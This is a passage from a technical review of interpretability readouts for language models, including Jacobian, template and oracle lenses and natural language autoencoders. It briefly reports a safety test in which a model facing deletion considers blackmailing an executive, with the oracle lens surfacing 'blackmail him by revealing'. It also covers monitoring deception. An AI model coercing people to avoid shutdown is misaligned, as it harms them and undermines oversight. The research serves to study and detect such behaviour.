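Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every set of 25 tokens, which is impossible in practice. Gradient pursuit approximates that point by adding one vector at a time. At each step, it picks the J-lens vector with the largest dot product with the remainder, adjusts the coefficients of all the vectors picked so far in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and recomputes the remainder. It stops after k vectors.

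Suppose that "spider" has the vector (1, 0), "spiders" has (0.96, −0.28) and "legs" has (0, 1), and that the activation is (2, 1). The activation's dot products with these vectors are 2, 1.64 and 1, so the two top-ranked words are "spider" and "spiders". Gradient pursuit also picks "spider" first, with a coefficient of 2, which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). This remainder has a dot product of −0.28 with "spiders" and 1 with "legs", so gradient pursuit picks "legs" next and rebuilds the activation exactly, without listing both "spider" and "spiders" as the ranking does.

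Gradient pursuit still prefers short sums, so it can go wrong in the same way as in the earlier "Douglas Adams" example.

The figure of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a vector from an equally large random set would. In the first third of the model, they stopped almost immediately. Between layers 38 and 92, they typically stopped after about 25 vectors, although the number varied between contexts. Even then, the vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did.

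Several J-lens vectors can belong to one concept, so 25 vectors do not amount to 25 separate thoughts. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 at any comma, counting all layers in the range, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. A word may therefore appear in a J-lens readout only because it is related to what the model is representing.

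## What averaging Jacobians keeps and cancels

The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many texts to keep a direction's general effect. But averaging also cancels effects that are strong in every text if they point in opposite directions in different texts.

### A direction that vanishes from the lens

Suppose that activations and final vectors both consist of two numbers. "Paris" has the unembedding row (1, 0), "yes" has (0, 1) and "no" has (0, −1). The first number in an activation is the amount of "Paris", and the second is the amount of "the claim is true". After the question "Is the claim right?", this second amount pushes the model towards "yes". After "Is the claim wrong?", it pushes the model towards "no". Write diag(p, q) for the matrix that multiplies the first number by p and the second by q. The Jacobians in the two contexts are then diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1), and if the contexts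 are equally common, their average is

J = diag(1, 0)

The lens maps the activation (1, 3) to (1, 0). It ranks "Paris" first and gives "yes" and "no" scores of zero, although the activation's second number is three times as large as the first and determines the answer in both contexts. Fitting on more texts doesn't help, because it only brings the average closer to diag(1, 0).

An unequal mix of contexts causes a different error. If the question in three-quarters of the texts is whether a claim is right, the average is diag(1, 0.5), and the activation (1, 3) becomes (1, 1.5). The lens then ranks "yes" first, even in contexts where the model is about to output "no".

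Averaging JᵀJ instead of J prevents the cancellation. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses this average to measure how differently an image network responds to two images. In the example, JᵀJ is diag(1, 1) in both contexts, so the average keeps the second direction. But the average gives only how much the output changes, not which way, so it can't be used to produce a list of words.

### Three factors that decide what survives

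Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. They borrow from Lyapunov theory, the mathematics of how small disturbances grow or die out in a changing system. Let K be the Jacobian from one position to a position some number of tokens later (the lag), and let v be a direction of length 1. The vector Kv is then the response to a small step along v. Three quantities describe the responses:

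- a, the size of the effect, is the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
- ρ_lag, the consistency across later tokens, compares the responses before and after averaging over lags. Take the mean response over lags in each context, average the lengths of these means, and divide by a.
- ρ_context, the consistency across contexts, is the length of the mean response over all contexts and lags, divided by the average length from the previous step.

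Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. When we multiply the three quantities, the denominators cancel, leaving the length of Jv, which is the direction's weight in the lens. The leading singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1, so for the lens

σ₁ = largest value of a × ρ_lag × ρ_context over all directions v

Each later singular direction maximises the same product among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

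The table applies the three factors to invented responses at two later tokens in two contexts. All the responses lie along one output direction, so a single number describes each.

| Direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | a | ρ_lag | ρ_context | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Alternates between tokens | 1, −0.8 | 1, −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 |
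| Depends on context | 1, 1 | −0.8, −0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The steady direction has the smallest effect on the model but six times the weight of the others. A document's topic is probably steady in this way, since it makes the same words more likely for many tokens. Grammatical information is more likely to alternate, because the words that usually follow a noun differ from those that follow a verb.

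The J-lens vectors for individual words also have this preference. Each one is a weighted sum of the singular directions, where a direction's weight is its singular value times its match with the word's unembedding row. In the Paris example, the J-lens vector for "yes" is zero, so the lens cannot give "yes" a positive score for any activation.

### Why the lens can explain so little variance

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions averaging keeps can therefore explain almost any share of the variance. Their proof uses two directions, like the example above. If the variance is 1 along the direction that survives and 99 along the one that cancels, all the J-lens vectors together explain 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing any Jacobian.

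This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space adds at most 10% of the variance beyond random directions, but it doesn't explain that figure, because the proof is equally consistent with 90%. The proof does show that the share of variance isn't evidence for or against the lens.

### Tests on open models and toy models

The product formula holds for any set of Jacobians, but experiments are needed to find out whether all three factors are high for the top J-lens directions or only one is, and whether this carries over to new text. Ostrow and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they fitted a lens from the middle layer to the last on 512 Wikipedia articles, then measured the factors for the lens's top 50 singular directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes.

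All three factors fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth in every model. The baselines were random directions, the directions of greatest variance, and two methods that look for slow or predictable change from token to token, and none gave such a clear ordering. But the directions of greatest variance had surprisingly large effects. On Qwen3-14B, their effects were as large as the J-lens's after the fifth direction, and the J-lens's advantage there came from consistency. The tests used one layer per model and a single fitting dataset, and they examined singular directions rather than the words that users of the lens read.

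To test cause and effect, the researchers trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with three hidden quantities. In one experiment, each quantity was a position on a ring of eight places. At each step, one position stayed put on average, another moved two places and the third moved four, to the opposite side. Information about the third quantity therefore supports opposite predictions at successive tokens. The theory predicts that the J-lens will rank the stationary quantity first and the fastest one last. The J-lens produced this order in all eight training runs at one layer and in seven of eight at the other.

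The results for consistency across contexts were noisier. The researchers made one quantity's effect reverse at random, so its consistency would be zero in an ideal predictor, but it was much higher in the transformers. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information in the same way in every context. If large models share this tendency, they have fewer cancelling directions than the theory allows, but so far the evidence comes from toy models.

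### Lenses for faster changes

The alternating direction in the table cancels only because the lens gives every lag the same sign. Ostrow and colleagues propose ω-J-lenses, which multiply the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. The ordinary lens is the case ω = 0. Setting ω to π reverses the sign at every second token, which gives the alternating direction a weight of 0.9 and the steady direction a weight of 0.

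In the toy transformers, the lens at each ω responded most to the hidden quantity that moved at the matching speed. Nobody has yet shown that these lenses can reveal anything useful in a language model, such as syntax. Most values of ω also give a matrix of complex numbers, so ranking words requires choosing how to turn complex scores into real ones. The lenses only address cancellation across tokens, so a direction whose effect depends on the context, like "the claim is true", can still cancel out at every ω.

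### A few pairs of positions dominate

A large Jacobian affects an average more than a small one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others included a position that influenced many later ones or was influenced by many earlier ones.

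They then fitted lenses using only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. The score is the number of layer-position combinations where a known intermediate concept is among the top ten words.

| Pairs used | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |

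Keeping the largest 10–20% looks like an easy improvement, although it did not help on multi-step factual questions. However, the score rewards a lens for showing the right word in more places without penalising it for showing that word where it doesn't belong. Selecting by size can't prevent the cancellation in the Paris example, because the two Jacobians are equally large.

### The least-squares reading and Stein's lemma

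Yan and colleagues also offer a different account of what the average means. Let y be the average of the model's final activations from the current position onwards. The best linear prediction of y from the activation h, in the sense of least squared error, uses the matrix

W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. With one number in and one out, this is the ordinary regression slope, the covariance of y and h divided by the variance of h. Yan and colleagues argue that the averaged Jacobian approximates W, so that a J-lens readout is roughly the best linear forecast of what the model will say.

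Their argument rests on Stein's lemma. If y = f(h) for a smooth function f, and h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), then

average of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

The left side is the average Jacobian in one dimension, and the right side is the regression slope. The proof uses integration by parts to show that the average of f′(h) equals minus the average of f(h)s(h), where s is the derivative of h's log probability density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance V, s(h) is −(h − μ)/V, and substituting this gives the lemma. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h has mean 0 and variance 1, both sides equal 3.

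The equality can fail badly for other distributions. If h is always either 1 or −1, then h³ equals h, so the regression slope is 1. But the derivative 3h² is 3 at both points, so the average Jacobian is still 3. Ostrow and colleagues object to the least-squares reading for this reason. Activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, and a few of them are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

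Yan and colleagues anticipate the objection and derive an exact formula for the gap, which depends on how far s departs from its Gaussian form. On Qwen3-8B, they found that the error shrinks towards the final layer. Their reading is therefore most accurate in the last few layers, where the lens is least needed because all the lenses give similar results.

The average Jacobian can also change when the model's outputs don't. In the ±1 example, we could redraw f so that it is flat near 1 and −1 but still passes through the same two points. The outputs would stay the same, but the average Jacobian would drop from 3 to 0. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *How to track your tangent space*: the J-lens's readouts depend partly on how a network responds to activations that it never produces. When they tried to fix this by keeping only the directions in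 which real activations vary, much of the signal cancelled in the middle and late layers, and the lens became substantially worse. The J-lens's success therefore seems to rely on the network behaving sensibly just outside its normal range, which training may encourage but doesn't guarantee.

### Why regression and Jacobians differ

Even perfectly Gaussian activations would not make the two methods agree, because y is not a function of h alone. Suppose that

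y = h + c

where h is the amount of "thanking" at one position and c is the amount that attention later brings in from other positions. Letters that express thanks once tend to do so again, so c is on average 0.8 times h. Regression attributes both parts to h and gives a slope of 1.8. The Jacobian holds c fixed, because changing h at this position doesn't change what the writer said elsewhere, and gives a slope of 1.

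If the later layers instead compute c from h, the Jacobian also includes c, but only to the extent that a small change in h affects it. This is the outside reviewer's point about "basketball" from the previous section. Suppose that a concept is absent (h = 0) in 99% of contexts and has strength 2 in the rest, and that later layers add 0.8h only when h is above 1. Regression on the points (0, 0) and (2, 3.6) again gives a slope of 1.8. The Jacobian is 1 where the concept is absent and 1.8 where it is present, so its average is 1.008.

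The advantage depends on the concept being rare in the fitting texts. If half of them contained it, the average Jacobian would be 1.4 and would include much of what later layers add.

The two methods also give different results in practice. *Sparse Readout Prism* fitted a Jacobian lens and a regression-based lens to the same 100 English texts for Qwen3.5-9B. The lenses' top words differed on 92% of test prompts at the earliest of four layers and on 49% at the latest. This is evidence against the idea that one lens approximates the other, at least in the middle of the model.

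The reviewer also suggested that averaging keeps useful directions because different parts of a model share them. Many parts read and write the concept "basketball", so it is efficient for them to use the same direction, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. A shared direction has similar effects in many contexts, so it survives averaging. If only one part writes a concept and only one other part reads it, they gain nothing from using a direction that other parts also use, and the lens may miss the concept.

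### Dependence on the fitting texts

What cancels depends on the mix of contexts in the fitting texts, so fitting on different texts can give a different readout of the same activation. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that, for a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, a J-lens fitted on English gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while one fitted on Chinese gave 伦敦 ("London") from the same activation.

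The table compares pairs of J-lenses, each fitted on 100 texts, on 80 prompts (90 for English and German). The ranges cover four layers in each model. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the same dictionary direction contributed most to the top word in both lenses. The directions come from a sparse dictionary learned from the rows of the unembedding.

| Model | Fitting languages | Different top word | Same main direction |
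|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
| Ministral 3 8B | English and other English texts | 1–8% | 96–99% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Chinese and other Chinese texts | 2–10% | 84–99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 29–80% | 36–81% |

The same-language rows show that random variation between samples can't explain the disagreement on Ministral. The Qwen experiment has no same-language control, but tripling the number of texts left the disagreement about the same. A J-lens can therefore be stable when refitted on similar texts and still depend heavily on their language.

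The language of a J-lens readout is poor evidence about the language of the computation unless it stays the same when the lens is fitted on text in another language. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This weakens Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that a model was working in English on a Chinese prompt, which they based on English words in the J-lens readouts.

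The concept is often more stable than the word. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top word, the same dictionary direction still contributed most in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In the other cases, the difference may be more than a translation. Someone auditing a model on specialised text should fit a second lens on that kind of text and give more weight to concepts that both lenses show.

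### How the R-lens changes early layers

Readouts from early layers are often noise. The R-lens tests whether this is the lens's fault by changing the backward pass while leaving the averaging alone. It makes three changes:

- It treats the divisor in each layer's normalisation as a constant. Normalisation gives the same result if the whole vector becomes longer, so its ordinary derivative along the vector itself is zero. With the divisor fixed, that part of the signal survives.
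- It freezes the gates in the feedforward layers, as in Golden's exact maps for single texts. In the earlier Swish example at x = 2, this means using the gate of 0.88 instead of the derivative of 1.09.
- It halves the derivative where a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the activation. If a layer computes h × h and h is 3, the output is 9. The ordinary derivative is 6, and multiplying it by h gives 18. Half of the derivative gives the correct 9.

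The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens on five kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, but it did better on the rest. The gain grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In one example, the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" from layer 4, and the J-lens only from layer 20. At the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

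A word that appears this early could just be an association of the input token. To check that the directions affect the model's answers, the developers removed the intermediate concept's direction from the activations on 30 multi-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens's. This is good evidence that some early layers contain usable concepts that the J-lens misses, so a model may begin to form such concepts before the J-lens's readouts become sensible.

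However, an R-lens matrix has a less direct interpretation because it no longer gives the effect of a small change in the activation. The derivative-based arguments above therefore don't apply to it. It is also still an average, so effects with opposite signs can cancel.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, which supplied two of the checks in the previous section, had a negative result. The logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium, where the median ranks at the remaining layer were 220 and 221. The small sample is unlikely to be the cause, since fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference, and the outside reviewer's team reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen3.6-27B with 25 texts.

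Much of the result is explained by the choice of measure, which was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens also did worst on this kind of measure in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments. Its strength there was finding intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test. GPT-2 is also unusually favourable to the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had noted.

A second test gives stronger evidence against the J-lens because it measured how well the lenses predicted each of the next five tokens, which a lens that counts effects on later text should do well. The J-lens was again clearly worse, and on GPT-2 medium its disadvantage was larger for tokens further ahead.

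Extremely large activations probably contributed. Leaving out the first 16 positions improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408, still far behind the logit lens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens at seven layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 test prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

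Another possible cause is the part of an activation that hardly changes between texts. A Jacobian describes how differences in activations affect the output, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation, including this constant part. If the constant part has large entries, its contribution to the result could outweigh everything specific to the text. Subtracting the average activation before applying the lens would test this.

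The replication shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's next words poorly. It is still unknown whether the J-lens can find intermediate concepts in GPT-2, and testing this would require questions easy enough for GPT-2 to solve.

### Sparse autoencoders on shaped activations

Researchers can also use the averaged Jacobian to choose which part of an activation to decompose. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, computed it for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and ranked its 2,304 singular directions by singular value. They called the top 1,536 "live" and the other 768 "quiet", then removed the quiet part of every activation before training an SAE, on the theory that directions with little average effect on the output carry less meaning.

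Without an SAE, this shaping helped classifiers that could use only a few entries of the activation. They were more accurate on one benchmark and about as accurate or slightly more accurate on another. With an SAE, the benefit mostly disappeared, apart from a consistent gain in one setting. Most of the improvement over existing SAEs came from a new encoder design that Noroozi and colleagues introduced in the same paper.

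They also measured how much the quiet part contributes to the model's predictions, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it unchanged. The live part alone scored 95% at one layer and 92% at the other. The SAE's reconstruction of the live part scored 89–94%. Adding the quiet part back raised this to 99% in every setting, so the model uses something in the quiet third of the space.

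A direction with a small singular value may have little effect in any context, or it may have large effects that cancel when averaged, like "the claim is true" in the Paris example. The singular value alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Ostrow and colleagues' first factor, the average size of the effect before cancellation, would distinguish them, and it would be worth measuring before discarding a direction.

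## Building readouts for whole words and phrases

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from a safety test in which a model learns that it will be wiped and has the chance to blackmail an executive. The J-lens's top entries included "black" and "ext", and a reader has to guess that they begin "blackmail" and, presumably, "extortion". On a question with photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, the closest entry was "phot". The concepts affected depend on how a model splits words into tokens. Qwen3.6-27B has a single token for "blackmail" but splits "eavesdropping" into four.

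Adding or averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens doesn't help because, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out, "black hole" and "hole black" then get the same vector. Extending the J-lens's derivatives to whole words is also awkward. The chance that the model writes "mail" depends on whether it has just written "black", so computing the derivative for "blackmail" requires sampling the word's first tokens.

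Some methods avoid the problem by building a vector for each phrase from example passages. Others train a language model to describe the activation in free text. The description can use any phrase, but it may include information that isn't in the activation.

### The template lens

A template is a vector that represents being about to say a particular word. Gurnee and colleagues build a template lens in five steps:

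1. Choose a list of words. They used about 12,700 common ones.
2. Ask a language model to write short passages for each word. Each passage ends just before the word would naturally come next and never contains it. The passages vary in topic, framing and register.
3. Run the model under study over the passages and average its activations at the final position. This gives one average, μ_w, for each word w at each layer.
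4. Subtract μ, the average over the passages for all words.
5. Multiply the result by the regularised inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction.

As an equation,

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number. To read an activation, take its dot product with every template for that layer and sort the words by score.

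The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot in general. Suppose that each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25, and that the average before "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (1, 0.5). Ignoring λ, the template is (1/4, 0.5/0.25), or (0.25, 2). An unrelated activation might differ from the overall average by (3, 0), which is not unusual with a variance of 4. Using the plain difference (1, 0.5) as the direction, this activation would score 3 and a typical "blackmail" activation only 1.25. With the template, the unrelated activation scores 0.75 and the "blackmail" activation scores 1.25, so the "blackmail" activation correctly scores higher.

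The λ term keeps directions with almost no variance from dominating. A variance of 0.0001 has an inverse of 10,000, but adding a λ of 0.01 to the variance before inverting it reduces the result to about 99.

### What the template formula assumes

Statisticians call t_w a linear discriminant. It is the best direction for separating activations that precede w from all the others if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so a better direction may exist. If activations were Gaussian and the chance of saying w depended only on the activation, a template would also roughly equal a J-lens vector, by Stein's lemma.

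The choice of passages matters as much as the formula because a template, like other directions estimated from examples, can reflect whatever else the passages share. A template for "blackmail", for example, may partly reflect crime stories in general. The method also assumes that a model represents a word with the same direction during other tasks as when it is about to output that word.

A template also depends on the other words in the list. The template for "blackmail" can include whatever blackmail shares with other crimes if the list contains general words. But if the list contains only crimes, step 4 subtracts most of that shared part, leaving what distinguishes blackmail from fraud or theft.

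### Tests by word length

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on 126 multi-step questions with unspoken intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. A lens succeeded if it put the concept in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts and much worse on longer ones, even when the researchers averaged its scores over a word's tokens. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

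They also swapped one concept for another inside the activations and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The pattern was the same over 112 pairs of concepts, 53 of them single-token. For example, when the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". The reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce either change.

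For single-token concepts, neither lens was clearly better. On these prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping, but the reverse was true on an older set of 50 prompts.

The template lens also has faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, because a template also captures whatever predicts the word. It also does surprisingly poorly at the end of the model, where the next word is almost settled. On transcripts where the next word was in its vocabulary, it ranked that word in its top ten only 67% of the time.

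A small set of words also ranked highly on many transcripts they had no apparent connection to. Gurnee and colleagues deleted these words from the list, which worked, though they admit it isn't a principled solution. The problem possibly arises because a plain dot product omits the constant that a full linear discriminant subtracts for each word. Without that constant, a template that points along the average activation would score highly on every text.

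Templates also take a lot of compute. Each word needs a few hundred runs of the model, and at 300 runs per word the full list takes 3.8 million runs.

### An independent fit on Qwen3.6-27B

*Template lens*, released on Hugging Face in August 2026, repeats the method on a much smaller scale. Its developer used 12 words with 64 passages each, fitting on 52 passages per word and testing on the other 12. The fit took 134 seconds on one graphics processor. The covariance matrix has no inverse without λ, because there are only 624 fitting passages and each activation has 5,120 numbers.

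On the test passages, the lens ranked the right word first in 31% of cases at the starting vectors, 63% at layer 12, 83% at layer 36 and 98% at the final layer. Guessing would give 8%. Accuracy at the starting vectors is above chance even though each vector encodes only the current token, so the last token of a passage must often give away which word comes next. Any template lens is worth testing on the starting vectors to see how much of its accuracy comes from such cues.

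The table compares the template lens at layer 60 with a J-lens fitted by Anthropic.

| Tokens in the word | Words | Template lens: right word ranked first | J-lens: first token in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 92% | 0% |

The template lens chose among 12 words, while the J-lens ranked 248,320 tokens. A random guess would succeed once in 12 attempts for the template lens and about once in 25,000 for the J-lens, so the two columns can't show which lens is more accurate. The J-lens does become less accurate as words get longer, which agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' result, while the template lens's accuracy hardly declines. Every test passage ends where the model should say the word, so the test doesn't cover intermediate concepts that the model leaves unspoken.

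Other parts of the replication were less successful. The median cosine similarity between single-token templates and the corresponding J-lens vectors was 0.115, about eight times what is typical for random directions but far from a match. The developer also tried a cruder kind of swap. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the answer from Russia to Germany, but the reverse swap only made the model mention *The Nutcracker*. A control swap of two irrelevant words also disturbed the text.

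The results depend heavily on the word list. In a second version with 175 words, many of them about deception and honesty, the right word came first in only 31% of cases at layer 60, compared with 97% for the 12-word version. The lens identified the right group of words, such as deception or honesty, in 65% of cases. The readout for "bluff" responded to "cliff". Thirteen templates were weak because Qwen rarely had the intended word among its 50 likeliest next tokens at the end of the passages. Refitting on only the passages where Qwen's predictions matched the intended word left too few passages and reduced accuracy.

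To correct for words that rank highly everywhere, this version reports how far a word scores above its usual level. The developer measured each template's usual score and spread on 3,936 positions of ordinary text. Results also depend on where the reading is taken. Six test concepts each ranked first of 175 at the tokens that implied them, but none was detected just before the answer. The developer cautions that the lens has not been shown to distinguish talking about deception from being deceptive, which a safety monitor would need to do.

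Full-sized lists now also exist outside Anthropic. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes templates for 13,731 words and phrases on the same Qwen model, scored by cosine similarity.

### Finding candidates without a fixed list

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which starts from the fragments that a J-lens or R-lens finds. It gives the model the original prompt and a fragment such as "black", and the model completes the fragment to "black hole" or "black coffee". To get a vector for each candidate, Concept Lens prompts the model to remember the concept and then read an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The vector is a weighted average of the activations on that sentence, after subtracting their usual values. The J-lens or R-lens matrix then converts the vector to the layer under study, where Concept Lens compares it with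 the activation.

To check that these vectors preserve meaning, the researchers split single-token words into two tokens, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They then looked for each split word's closest match among 500 J-lens vectors. The closest match was the right word in at least 98% of cases on all five models tested, compared with at most 67% when they averaged the two fragments' vectors instead.

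On 2,400 questions per model, Concept Lens put the intermediate concept in its top ten for 37% of questions with the J-lens and 55% with the R-lens, compared with 22% for the template lens. The method's inventors ran this comparison, which may have favored it, but the gap is large. When they added the correct concept to the candidates by hand, success rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and lens, so most failures occurred because the model never proposed the concept. One weakness is that the model sees the prompt while proposing candidates, so a phrase may be on the list because it suits the text, and only the scoring step ties it to the activation.

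### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens also works without a fixed list, but it requires training two extra models. The first, the reconstructor, learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a template vector, and its weights then stay fixed. The second, the oracle, receives an activation and proposes a short list of phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a nonnegative sum of the phrases' vectors comes close to the activation.

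On Claude Haiku 4.5, this explained 31% of the whitened variance in the assistant's turns on average. Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, rebuilding only the first coordinate explains 99% of the ordinary variance but 50% of the whitened variance. The 31% therefore can't be compared with the scores of most SAEs.

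The phrases can be much more informative than single tokens. In the blackmail test, the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him" at a harmless-looking word in an email's sign-off. In a program with a bug, it gave "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake. At most positions the phrases look like predictions of the coming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places they often read like comments on the situation. Ordinary continuations from those same places contained no such comments.

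*Oracle Lens*, an independent version for Qwen3.6-27B, explains about 18% of the whitened variance with eight phrases. The phrases it was trained to imitate explain 48%, which sets the ceiling. Increasing the training examples from 10,000 to 200,000 raised the explained share only from 16% to 18%, so a lack of examples is probably not the main obstacle.

*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tests such a lens carefully. Qwen3.6-27B read short programs with bugs, and the lens described its activation at the end of each file ten times. For the main items, Qwen could predict the faulty output and explain the bug when asked, but never mentioned the bug when continuing the file. So if the lens missed one of these bugs, the reason was not that Qwen had failed to understand the program.

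In one program, orders reduce a product's stock to −2. Nine of the ten descriptions stated a negative result, and one gave −2 exactly. In another program, the total is −53.52, and the descriptions gave negative totals such as −5, −12.5 and −34. But none mentioned a battery at 104%, or any of seven bugs that produced wrong but ordinary-looking amounts. No description explained why a program failed. On corrected versions of the programs, the false-alarm rate was 0.5%. This lens can evidently detect some kinds of result, such as a negative number or an empty list, but it is unreliable about exact values.

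### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of phrases with a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's starting vector and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If z is the description, training minimises

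|h − reconstructor(z)|²

averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a lower error more likely.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which are guesses at what a language model would represent internally at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance, and joint training then raises this to 60–80%.

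An NLA does not write the activation as a sum of directions, so it doesn't need the linear representation hypothesis and may find information that linear methods miss. But this also means that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given claim in the description. The method is also slow. Joint training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long.

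The descriptions do contain information. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

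Most of the individual claims are nevertheless unreliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. A separate language model used the descriptions to answer questions about the text and to pick its true continuation from ten options. The paper also checked each claim in the descriptions against the source text.

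| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The last column may overstate the problem, because a claim the text doesn't support could still describe something the model inferred or expected. But many errors are inventions. For a text that gives a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

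General claims are more reliable than specific ones. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 got 64% of themes, 28% of names and other entities, and 24% of details right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes.

### Why good reconstruction does not prevent invention

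*how robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one normally and one from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After the joint training, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 67%, so a description can score well even if little else in it is true.

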